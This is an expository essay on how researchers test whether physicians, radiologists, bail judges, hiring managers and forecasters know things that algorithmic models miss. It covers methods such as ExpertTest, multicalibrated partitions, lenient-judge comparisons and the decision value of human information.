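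The score converts its measurements into a few bands, which made it possible to find 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 956 of these pairs, a swap changes nothing because the two patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the physicians had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome and sent the other one home, so a swap raises the loss. In the remaining 2, they had done the reverse. The p-value was 1 in 1,001, the lowest possible with 1,000 shuffles. If coin tosses had decided which patient to admit in each of the 44 pairs, the chance of getting at least 42 right would have been less than one in ten billion.

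The result is the same under any sensible loss, however it weighs wrongful discharges against needless admissions. Each swap that changes the number of mistakes either adds one of each or removes one of each.

Still, the whole result rests on 88 patients. Around fifteen of the 42 favourable pairs would have to be reversed before chance became a reasonable explanation, so the result is not fragile, but a smaller study could easily have missed it. With only the 100 closest pairs, six counted. They split five to one, with a p-value of 0.061. The number is small because a pair can count only if the physicians sent one of the two patients home, which they rarely did. The evidence therefore mostly shows that they chose those patients well. A yes-or-no decision does not record whether they could also rank the patients they admitted.

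Taken at face value, the rejection means that some physicians, for some patients, acted on information about the outcome that the nine items do not contain. They might have known that a patient was taking blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores this medication, and the patient's electronic record may not mention it either. Physicians might also have used the actual blood count, which the score reduces to a band. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the unbanded measurements. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps raised the loss and 6 lowered it, so the bands are probably not the whole explanation, though none of these pairs were identical.

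Differences among the three hospitals could also produce the pattern. If one hospital received sicker patients and its physicians therefore admitted more readily, decisions and outcomes would be correlated even if no physician could tell which of their own patients were sicker. The hospital's name would count statistically as private information because the score omits it, but anyone could easily add it to a model. The same is true of a medication list.

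### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the judgement has no influence on the outcome. This is true for a weather forecaster but might not be for an emergency physician. The definition of an adverse outcome includes urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, which a patient in hospital has more opportunity to receive than one at home. If two equally ill patients have bleeding that would stop by itself, the one in hospital might still have endoscopic treatment and count as an adverse outcome, while the one at home recovers and counts as a success. The physician would then appear to have foreseen a difference that the admission produced. In all 42 favourable pairs, the patient with the adverse outcome was the one admitted to hospital, and the other was sent home.

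Alur and colleagues offer a partial answer. At these hospitals a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the treatment, and the records show whether a discharged patient came back. Those return records also address much of the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is seen only for cases that were decided one way. In their later paper on the same patients, Alur and colleagues argue that a physician's decision cannot alter how severe the condition is at that moment. That is true, but they measured treatment, death and return visits, not severity. They could see return visits only within the same hospital system, so they may have missed relapses treated elsewhere. Good hospital care would bias the results in the opposite direction, by preventing deaths among admitted patients.

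If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine items, admission itself would have to produce the split of 42 to 2. To do so, it would have to multiply the odds of an adverse outcome by about 21, for example by raising the probability from 2 to 30 per cent. Many patients who would have been fine at home would then have been treated because they were admitted. However, with only two contrary pairs the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a true ratio of about six. Admission seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could well explain part of it, and we cannot tell from the study how much.

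Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Discretion in the Loop* that this difficulty is general. They consider people who act to change the outcome of a case, such as university advisers who help students at risk of dropping out. An action counts as expertly targeted only if it improves the outcome, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm lacks, and it works better for that student because of that fact. In one of their examples, an adviser learned that a student could not walk far and planned a timetable with classrooms close together. They show that a world with such expertise and a world without it can produce identical records of inputs, actions and outcomes. If actions and outcomes are still related among cases with the same inputs, then the actions affected the outcomes, or the advisers used outside information, or both.

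They then ran an adapted ExpertTest on 424 students at Georgia State University, who had 3,507 meetings with advisers over four years. Of 20 kinds of advice, five were significantly related to a student's grades or to staying enrolled. Three of the five were associated with lower grades, including talking to a student about slow progress towards a degree. These talks might do harm, but more likely advisers have them with students who are already in trouble. Recognising those students is a kind of knowledge, and a test for good outcomes alone would miss it. The link between recommending a timetable and staying enrolled can be explained without any special knowledge on the adviser's part, since students who ask about next term's timetable already intend to come back.

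Schechtman and colleagues could not settle such questions from the numbers alone, so they also read the advisers' notes and found many references to money problems, family circumstances and career plans. This is good evidence that the advisers had private information and used it. The researchers were more generous in estimating that two thirds of all the advice was plausibly expert, because they counted every instance of the five significant kinds. They also matched students mainly on what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who merely noticed last term's bad grades would therefore seem to have outside information, even though an early-warning system could easily be given those grades too.

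### Cases that no model can tell apart

ExpertTest gives one result for a whole set of cases, but a hospital would like to know which patients a physician should look at. In their later paper, Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of patients, too few to distinguish good judgement from luck. The problem is worse with X-rays because no two images are identical.

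Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get round this by relaxing what it means for cases to look the same. They choose a class of models, F, which could be a single risk score, a set of existing image classifiers, or all decision trees up to a certain size. Cases belong together if no model in F can do much to predict which of them will turn out differently. Formally, a group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

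|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Average risk may differ greatly between groups, for example 10 per cent in one and 80 per cent in another. But within a group, the models' predictions barely help to distinguish higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. Computer scientists call a division of all the cases into such groups a multicalibrated partition.

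If F contains only a few models, one can group the cases so that each model gives the same prediction for every case in a group, because a prediction that never varies cannot covary with anything. For an infinite class, a procedure called boosting builds a predictor in stages, each time looking for a model in F that reduces the error among cases with similar predicted risk. When no model reduces the error further, the bands of similar predicted risk become the groups.

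The main theorem concerns a straight line, fitted within each group, that predicts the outcome from human judgement alone. If outcomes and judgements both lie between 0 and 1, the line's squared error in a group is lower than that of any model in F by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome in that group, minus 2α to allow for imperfect grouping.

The proof is short. Within a group, no model in F can beat the group's average by more than 2α, because a model that did would have to covary with the outcome. A straight line fitted to the human judgement beats the average by the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, divided by the variance of the judgement. The judgement lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most one quarter, and the line therefore beats the average by at least four times the squared covariance.

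Suppose half of the patients in a group have an adverse outcome, and a physician admits 70 per cent of those patients and 30 per cent of the others, which is half of the group overall. The covariance between the decision and the outcome is 0.10. Predicting the group average for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25, and using the physician's decision lowers it by four times the square of the covariance, or 0.04, to 0.21. If the covariance were zero, the line would be flat and the physician's decision would not change the prediction. A physician who was reliably wrong would be as useful as one who was reliably right, because the line would slope downwards and the decision would still improve the prediction.

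When the models give yes-or-no answers, a companion theorem turns the covariance into a test. If, in each group, some model in F could account for everything the human judgement reveals about the outcome, the covariance between judgement and outcome could not exceed the square root of α/2. A larger covariance proves that no model in F can replace the person. For the physician above, that conclusion would require α below 0.02.

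Replacing "no algorithm that uses these inputs" with "no model in F" makes the test practical, but it also changes what a positive result means. The person may have private information, or may be using the same inputs in a way that the models in F cannot. Only the second explanation fits the chest X-ray study in Alur and colleagues' paper, because the radiologists saw only the X-ray. Eight leading image classifiers and three radiologists judged 500 X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and neither group was clearly better overall. All eight classifiers reported atelectasis on 148 of the images (29.6 per cent). Their answers therefore could not distinguish which of those patients had it, but the radiologists' answers were still related to whether the patient did.

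The radiologists' answers contained information, but a hospital that let them overrule the classifiers would have gained almost no accuracy. The percentages reported for the group imply that 106 of the 148 lungs had collapsed and 42 had not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, and so got 107 right, against 106 for the classifiers that labeled every lung as collapsed. The second radiologist got 97 right and the third 107. The correct answers were also decided by a majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same images, so a habit that radiologists share would look like insight.

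In another study they reanalysed, people looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape room, a game of puzzles against the clock, and guessed whether each group had got out. An algorithm built from small decision trees used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2 per cent of the time, and the best set of human judges 67.3 per cent. Yet within every set of photographs that the trees could not divide further, the human guesses still helped to predict success. Here people did have information that the inputs lacked, because they saw the whole photograph. Their guesses might add less to a model that took the image itself as input.

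For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used decision trees with up to three levels of questions, which reduced the number of groups from 669 to 7. In 724 patients they had set aside for testing, the physicians' decisions were still informative within these groups. Adding the decisions to the group averages lowered the squared error over all the patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The physicians' extra information is thus much easier to detect than to use, at least when the aim is a better average forecast and each physician gives only a yes or a no.

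The groups may be more useful for dividing the work between physicians and automated rules. In each of the seven, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physician, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One policy is to admit everyone in the group with a predicted risk of at least 90 per cent and leave the rest to physicians. Physicians admitted all of those patients anyway, so this policy results in the same mistakes while automating 7.6 per cent of decisions. Another policy leaves only one group to physicians and automates 86 per cent of decisions. It cuts needless admissions from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent of the patients who could have gone home, but the share of adverse outcomes it catches drops from 99.7 to 97.4 per cent, below the 99 per cent recommended in guidelines. The researchers compared all these policies on the same 724 patients, so the most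 attractive ones would probably perform slightly worse on new patients.

Information that improves a prediction may still not change a decision. A better rain forecast, for example, makes no difference to someone who would take an umbrella either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found an extreme case among radiologists whose readings of chest X-rays clearly improved a model's predictions. When the researchers counted correctly ruling out a disease as worth five times as much as correctly finding one, the radiologist's reading would not have changed the best decision in an average of 97.4 per cent of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most sharply.

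## What overrides at work reveal

Radiologists in a study give an answer for every image, but courts and firms seldom keep such complete records. They usually have the model's advice, a note of whether anyone followed it, and some of the outcomes. The obvious way to look for private information in these records is to check how the overrides turned out. If a manager repeatedly rejects applicants the model recommends, and the people she hires do well, she seems to know something the model doesn't.

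She could have the same record without knowing anything, because nobody finds out how the applicants she turned down would have sold.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Much of the careful work on this problem concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a risk score in the file. The judge has to predict misconduct, which usually means a missed court date or a new arrest before the trial. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back. Outcomes are known only for the defendants judges chose to release, who are not a random sample.

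Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, and the model recommends releasing 800 of them. The judge also releases 800, but not quite the same ones.

| Model's advice | Judge's decision | Defendants | Misconduct on record | Misconduct if all had gone free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 700 | 140 | 140 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | unknown | 5 |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Detain | Detain | 100 | unknown | 45 |

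An analyst sees every column of the table except the last. Of the defendants the judge released against the model's advice, 15 per cent misbehaved, compared with 20 per cent of those she released in line with it, so her leniency looks well judged. The analyst has to guess the rate for the 100 defendants she detained against the model's advice. A natural guess is 20 per cent, the rate among the other defendants the model recommended releasing. On that guess, the model's choices would have led to 160 cases of misconduct, whereas hers led to 155, so she seems to have done better than the model.

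In fact only five of those 100 would have misbehaved. Perhaps she was harsh with them because she distrusts people from out of state. The model's choices would have led to 145 cases, ten fewer than hers, because her harsh overrides did more harm than her lenient ones did good. But the harsh overrides are the ones with no outcome on record. She does better than the model if more than 15 of the 100 would have misbehaved, and worse if fewer would have.

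More sophisticated guesses have the same weakness. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods for filling in the missing outcomes depend on assumptions nobody can verify. The missing outcomes can also distort the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. Suppose judges had always been good at spotting which homeless defendants would fail to return to court, and had detained them. A score built on the homeless defendants who were released would then make homelessness look less risky than it is.

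### Other goals, and decisions that change what happens

A person may also override a model because she has a goal that the recorded outcome doesn't measure. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the *omitted payoff* problem. It is worst in sentencing, where judges ordinarily consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk. Stevenson and Doleac studied the effects of introducing risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants even when their scores were high. The judges could see the scores, so they presumably thought youth was a reason for mercy regardless of the risk.

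Bail judges have a narrower task, but their motives can vary too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual habits soon after, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges' private information is unlikely to have changed with the election, so their motives probably did.

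Even two judges who care only about misconduct may differ in how much of it they will tolerate. A strict judge can agree with the model about which defendants are riskier and still override it every day, because she detains people at a lower level of risk. To remove this difference, researchers compare a judge with the model at the same release rate, as in the table, where both release 800.

A decision may also change the outcome. The same difficulty arose in ExpertTest with the bleeding patients. A judge can release a defendant on condition that he enters drug treatment, and a manager who hires someone against the model's recommendation may give the new hire extra help because she wants to be proved right.

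### Borrowing outcomes from a more lenient judge

In many courts, the schedule determines which judge hears a case, so judges who work the same shifts receive similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) therefore used the decisions of lenient judges in New York City to learn about people whom stricter judges would have detained.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80.

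1. Take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record. Say 18 of them misbehaved.
2. Let the model pick the ten it considers riskiest, and treat them as detained. If six of the ten misbehaved, the remaining 80 account for 12 cases.
3. Look at the strict judge's own 80. Say 15 of them misbehaved.

The strict judge received similar people and released just as many, but with three more cases of misconduct. The model therefore chose the ten extra people to detain better than she did. This comparison required no guesses about missing outcomes.

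The method does not cover the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. Any private information she has went into choosing them, so the winner in this comparison is a lenient judge helped by a model, not a model alone. *Man and machine* describes how researchers have simulated several release practices for such defendants, to reflect different assumptions about what the judges might have seen in them.

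Rambachan (2022) raises a more general objection in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions, and Rambachan shows that conclusions from pooled decisions depend on assuming that the judges share the same goals and private information. If a few judges have a lot of private information and most have none, the pooled result will be disappointing and will hide the few who do.

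### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore looked at judges one at a time. Their study is also closer to the question here, because the judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. It covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The version published in 2025 reports the same main result.

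The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. The report also included information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone number, and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

To evaluate the algorithm, the researchers needed the average risk of everyone it would have released, including people the judges had detained. A judge who released all of them would have revealed it directly. Where no judge did, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a straight line through the points, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent for defendants the algorithm recommended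 releasing and 14.7 per cent for all defendants. The researchers repeated this at other cut-offs to compare every judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

On average, the defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released people at random. Assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant would have been almost useless, because it puts the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

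The comparison with random release needs some caution, because it has a standard error of 14 points and an odd implication. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent misbehaved. If the true rate for everyone is 14.7 per cent, then only about 9 per cent of the people they detained would have misbehaved, which would make the detained much safer than the released. Part of the explanation may be money, since the study counts defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, however low their risk. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors, as a change of one point in the 14.7 would move the 9 by about six points. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the least favourable values beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did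 worse.

Other goals don't seem to explain it either. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. They may not always obey, so the researchers repeated the analysis for missed court dates alone, for new arrests alone, and with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. With that weighting, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were deliberately sparing some groups. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

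Luck could explain why 10 per cent of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm, but luck should not last. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise. They also separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm from all the others. The weaker judges raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Experience did not predict which group a judge was in, though former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger one. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

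To test whether the stronger judges had private information, the researchers trained a new model to imitate each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their imitation and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference in performance between the groups therefore came from the part of their decisions that the shared inputs could not explain.

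For the weaker judges, much of that part was probably noise. One source was their reaction to earlier cases, which gave them no information about the current defendant. After they heard a case in which a person out on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate stayed the same.

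It is harder to say what the stronger judges knew. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, so they had little chance to learn from the defendant's manner. Yet even with the additional facts in the report, the imitation accounted for hardly any of the stronger judges' advantage. In a survey, these judges attached more importance than the others to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. They were also 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. The stronger judges may therefore have succeeded by preventing misconduct instead of foreseeing it. That would still require valuable knowledge of what a defendant needed, but it wouldn't show that they could tell better than the algorithm who was dangerous.

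### What private information could excuse

Someone could defend even the weakest judge by saying that she must have seen something the records leave out. Rambachan shows that this defence can always succeed if we assume nothing about what the detained defendants would have done, because perhaps all of them would have fled and the judge somehow knew it. It also succeeds in most cases if every recorded fact about a defendant can affect how much she minds a mistake, because she can then have a separate standard for each type of person. We can call her decisions mistaken only if we limit both what the detained defendants might have done and which recorded facts can affect her standard.

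Lenient judges' records can limit how many of the defendants detained by stricter judges would have failed to appear in court. Suppose a lenient judge releases 980 of every 1,000 defendants with a clean record, and 49 of them fail to appear. Even if the 20 detained defendants would all have failed to appear, the total would be at most 69 per 1,000. A stricter judge with similar defendants releases 900 of every 1,000, and 45 of them fail to appear. Therefore, at most 24 of the 100 defendants the stricter judge detained would have failed to appear (69 minus 45).

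The limit on goals is an assumption about which facts may affect the judge's values. A researcher might allow her to be harsher to defendants of one race, for example, but assume that a history of missed court dates matters to her only as a sign of risk. Among defendants of the same race, her decisions should then satisfy

max μ₁(x) ≤ min μ̄₀(x)

Here x is a type of defendant, such as those with a clean record, μ₁(x) is the share of released defendants of that type who failed to appear, and μ̄₀(x) is the largest share of detained defendants of that type who could have failed to appear if released. The left side is the highest μ₁(x) among the types she released, and the right side is the lowest μ̄₀(x) among the types she detained.

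A sensible judge uses whatever private information she has to estimate each defendant's risk, then releases people below some threshold and detains people above it. The average estimated risk must therefore be below the threshold among those she releases and above it among those she detains. Suppose she also releases many defendants with a long history of missed court dates, and 40 per cent of them fail to appear. No private information could justify both decisions, because releasing these defendants requires a threshold of at least 40 per cent, while detaining the people with clean records requires one of at most 24 per cent.

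Rambachan applied this test to judges in New York City from 2008 to 2013 and estimates that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear in court. They reacted too little to the recorded facts, mainly with defendants at very high or very low risk. Replacing only those mistaken decisions with an algorithm's would not have made results worse and might have improved them by up to 20 per cent, on a measure that weighs missed court dates against detention and assumes the worst about missing outcomes. Replacing all the decisions could have made results up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weights.

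The 20 per cent is a minimum, and it doesn't conflict with the 90 per cent in the other city because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues looked for judges who did worse than an algorithm, while Rambachan looked for judges whose mistakes no private information could explain. The judges who passed his test may have private information, or may just have made mistakes too small to detect. Those who failed may also have had private information, since a judge can know a good deal about a defendant and still misread the file.

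### Managers, merchants and planners

Employers' records have the same gap. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, got around it by comparing managers instead of applicants. They studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers hire against its recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner than those hired by colleagues who faced similar applicants. If managers had made these exceptions because they knew more than the test could measure, their hires should have stayed longer.

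Managers might have chosen more talented workers who were less likely to stay, but the researchers thought this unlikely after checking output per hour in some of the firms. In an early draft, they argued that managers made exceptions because they were biased, not because they were better informed. In the published paper, they conclude only that better information was not the sole reason. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because a manager's exceptions, like a clinician's, can turn out badly on average and still include some worth keeping.

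An experiment can address the problem more directly by varying whether people are allowed to override. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car parts retailer. The firm let its merchants override a data-driven tool, on the theory that they might have information the tool lacked. Overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products in the growth stage, when demand is still building. This makes sense if the tool relied on past sales, which are a poor guide to demand for a product that is just catching on. The judges' results depended on who was overriding, but these varied with the kind of product, so a firm could act on them without having to identify its best merchants.

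Overrides are easiest to score in sales forecasting, because the computer's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual sales can all be recorded. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts in four supply-chain companies and concluded that planners adjusted them far too readily. The planners' official reason was to allow for exceptional circumstances that the computer's forecast did not take into account. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) report that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

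The researchers attribute this to optimism. An earlier version by Fildes and colleagues (2006) found that planners used market intelligence far less effectively when it pointed to higher demand than when it pointed to lower demand. A planner who hears about a coming promotion has private information, but she may overestimate the resulting sales. She may also raise forecasts deliberately, even when she believes they are already right, if running out of stock gets her into more trouble than having too much. Interpreting her overrides therefore requires knowing what she was trying to do, even when every outcome is on record.

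### When an override is evidence

A single override that turns out well is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and a high rate of overriding is no evidence at all. The evidence is much stronger when a person approves the same share of cases as the model, does better on an outcome she was aiming for, and keeps doing so in later cases. It is stronger still if she wrote down her reason before the outcome was known, because the firm can then check whether that reason tends to be right. For example, the firm might find that overrides based on "inherited his largest client" usually turn out well, even if those based on "seemed evasive" usually turn out badly.

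The firm still wouldn't know how the applicants the manager rejected would have performed. The most direct way to find out is to hire a few of the applicants she wants to reject, chosen at random, and see how they sell. That costs money, and a court could not ethically do the same by releasing defendants it believed to be dangerous. But a firm that hires dozens of salespeople a year could afford it, and after a few years it would know whether to trust her rejections.

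The absence of overrides is just as hard to interpret, since a manager can have extra information about the client and still follow the model. Someone who always moves her own forecast the same fraction of the way towards the model's departs from its advice constantly, but without singling out the cases where she knows more.

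## What private information is worth

Suppose the firm is satisfied that the manager learns something about applicants from her interviews that the model can't get from their CVs. It still has to decide whether the interviews are worth an hour of her time, and a test for private information can't settle that.

Decision theorists define the *value of information* as the gain in expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker would get from it. An ideal decision-maker knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each outcome, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No manager is like this, but the definition separates the worth of what she knows from her skill in using it. If R stands for the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff with the sources in brackets, the *marginal value* of her private information is

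R(model and manager) − R(model)

### One impression, two applicants

For simplicity, suppose each hire turns out either good or bad. A good hire is worth +1, a bad one −1, and a rejected applicant 0. The interview gives the manager a favourable or an unfavourable impression, which is right 80 per cent of the time for both good and bad applicants, regardless of their CVs.

If a firm gains 1 from a successful hire and loses 1 from an unsuccessful one, it breaks even on average when it hires applicants to whom the model gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Suppose an interview leaves a favourable impression of half of these applicants, and those applicants have an 80 per cent chance of success. Hiring one of them gains the firm 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The firm rejects the other half and gets nothing, so the impression is worth 0.30 per applicant interviewed.

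If the model instead gives an applicant a 90 per cent chance of success, hiring without an interview has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Of 100 such applicants, 26 will make an unfavourable impression, but 18 of those 26 are good. Their chance of success is still 69 per cent, so the firm should hire them anyway. The impression never changes the decision, so it is worth nothing.

The manager's impression is still informative, because it moves the forecast from 90 per cent to either 97 or 69, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.090 to 0.075. If the firm paid the manager for accurate forecasts, the impression would be worth about 0.015 per applicant. In general, with payoffs of +1 and −1, the impression is worth most when the model's probability is 50 per cent, and nothing when it is at least 80 per cent or at most 20.

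Those limits depend on the payoffs. Suppose a bad hire costs the firm 5, perhaps because it can't easily dismiss people. It should then hire only applicants with a better than five in six chance of success. The applicant at 50 per cent stays below that threshold even after a good interview, so interviewing that person has no value. The applicant at 90 per cent starts above the threshold but falls below it after a bad interview. Interviewing such applicants and rejecting those who do badly raises the expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.62.

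| What counts as payoff | Worth of the impression, model at 50% | Worth of the impression, model at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Good hire +1, bad hire −1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Good hire +1, bad hire −5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Reduction in squared error | 0.09 | 0.015 |

The manager knows the same things in every row. We can't say what her impression is worth without specifying what the firm gains and loses by its decisions.

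None of the entries is negative, and none could be for an ideal decision-maker, because she can always ignore what she has learnt. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the theorem that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change what she does. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967.

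Skyrms spells out the theorem's assumptions. Getting the information must not change the situation, as it does in his example from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Interviews can do the same if they put off good applicants. The agent must also be sure that she will respond sensibly to whatever she learns. Real people can't be sure of that, and someone who counts the same evidence twice may make worse decisions with more information.

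### News that changes the plan

The radiologists whose readings seldom changed the best decision were in the same position as the manager facing a 90 per cent applicant. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking to the model's preferred action after hearing from that person. They then applied three payoff rules to the same chest X-rays, with five radiologists each judging five conditions.

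When finding a disease and ruling one out counted equally, the radiologists' readings that improved the forecast most also tended to have the most value for the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. When finding a disease counted five times as much as ruling one out, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). When ruling one out counted five times as much, the readings had no decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

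This matters when a hospital can have radiologists check only some of the images. With equal payoffs and one image in ten checked, choosing images by their expected value to the decision produced 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 images than using the classifier alone. Choosing them by the expected improvement in the forecast produced 4.6 more, only slightly better than the 3.9 from choosing at random. These gains are unusually large because the classifier was weak. Checking images at random corrected a net four in ten of those checked, and a better classifier would leave much less to correct. When ruling out disease counted five times as much, no practical way of choosing images produced more than a very small gain.

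Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, apply the same idea to facts that a person could tell an AI agent. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a human or simulated operator holds facts missing from the agent's records. A solver computes how much each fact matters to the best plan, using the worst-case loss from not knowing it rather than the average used in the interview example. In one task, learning that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the best set of routes, but learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not, though an operator would have no reason to think the second fact less important.

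Even very bad news can be worthless in this sense if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so learning the price in advance saves no money. Learning the true price of maltose is worth something because it changes the best recipe.

Four leading language models, acting as the agent, uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of similar-sounding facts that did not, so they were evidently not much better than chance at working out what to ask. Their first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts from the start, so the operators' knowledge was very valuable and the models mostly failed to obtain it.

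### Worth alone and worth alongside the model

The value of a fact also depends on what else the decision-maker knows. In the two-vehicle task, the 10:00 deadline matters a lot to an agent that has only the records, but hardly at all to one that knows the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride matters only in combination with the other hidden facts.

Like the ride limit, interviews can be worth more with the model than without it. Suppose half of the firm's applicants have a 50 per cent chance of being good and half have a 90 per cent chance, and the payoffs are again +1 and −1. A firm with no information should hire everyone, since 70 per cent of them are good, and would earn 0.40 per applicant. The model alone doesn't improve on this, because the firm breaks even on the weaker half whether it hires them or not. Interviews alone raise the payoff to 0.50, and interviews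 together with the model raise it to 0.55, so interviews are worth 0.10 to a firm without the model and 0.15 to a firm with it. Without the model, the firm has to reject everyone who interviews badly, including people with excellent CVs whose bad interview was probably misleading.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that the ratio of marginal value to stand-alone value can be anything from zero upwards. They state the result for an AI's advice to a person, but the same mathematics applies to what a person's information adds to an AI. The ratio can be very high, for example, with a rare disease that doctors treat only when they are fairly sure of it. If neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis is enough to justify treatment, each is worth nothing alone, but the two together may justify it. The ratio is near zero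 when one source mostly repeats the other. A firm therefore can't work out how much the manager adds to the model from how well she does without it.

### Estimating the value from records

In the interview example, the probabilities were given. A firm would have to estimate them from past cases, and the most developed method comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They define the *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV) of some information V, given decisions D that a person or a model already makes, as

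ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

To value the manager's contribution, D is the model's predictions and V is her judgements. An earlier paper by Guo and colleagues wrote out this case directly, as the value of human decisions beyond AI predictions. Swapping the two gives the value of the model to somebody who already has the manager's judgement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that forecasts the outcome from the AI's prediction and the manager's judgement together.
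2. Fit another that forecasts it from the AI's prediction alone.
3. For each past applicant, use each forecast to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.
4. Work out what each action would have earned, given how the applicant actually turned out, and average the difference.

The last step requires an outcome for every applicant, including those the firm rejected, so the problem of selective labels applies fully here. Fitting the forecasts too closely can also make information look valuable when it isn't. If every applicant's file is different, each file can then seem to predict its own outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore test each forecast on cases not used to fit it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) also group similar cases and reject any grouping that does clearly better on the data used to build it than on new data.

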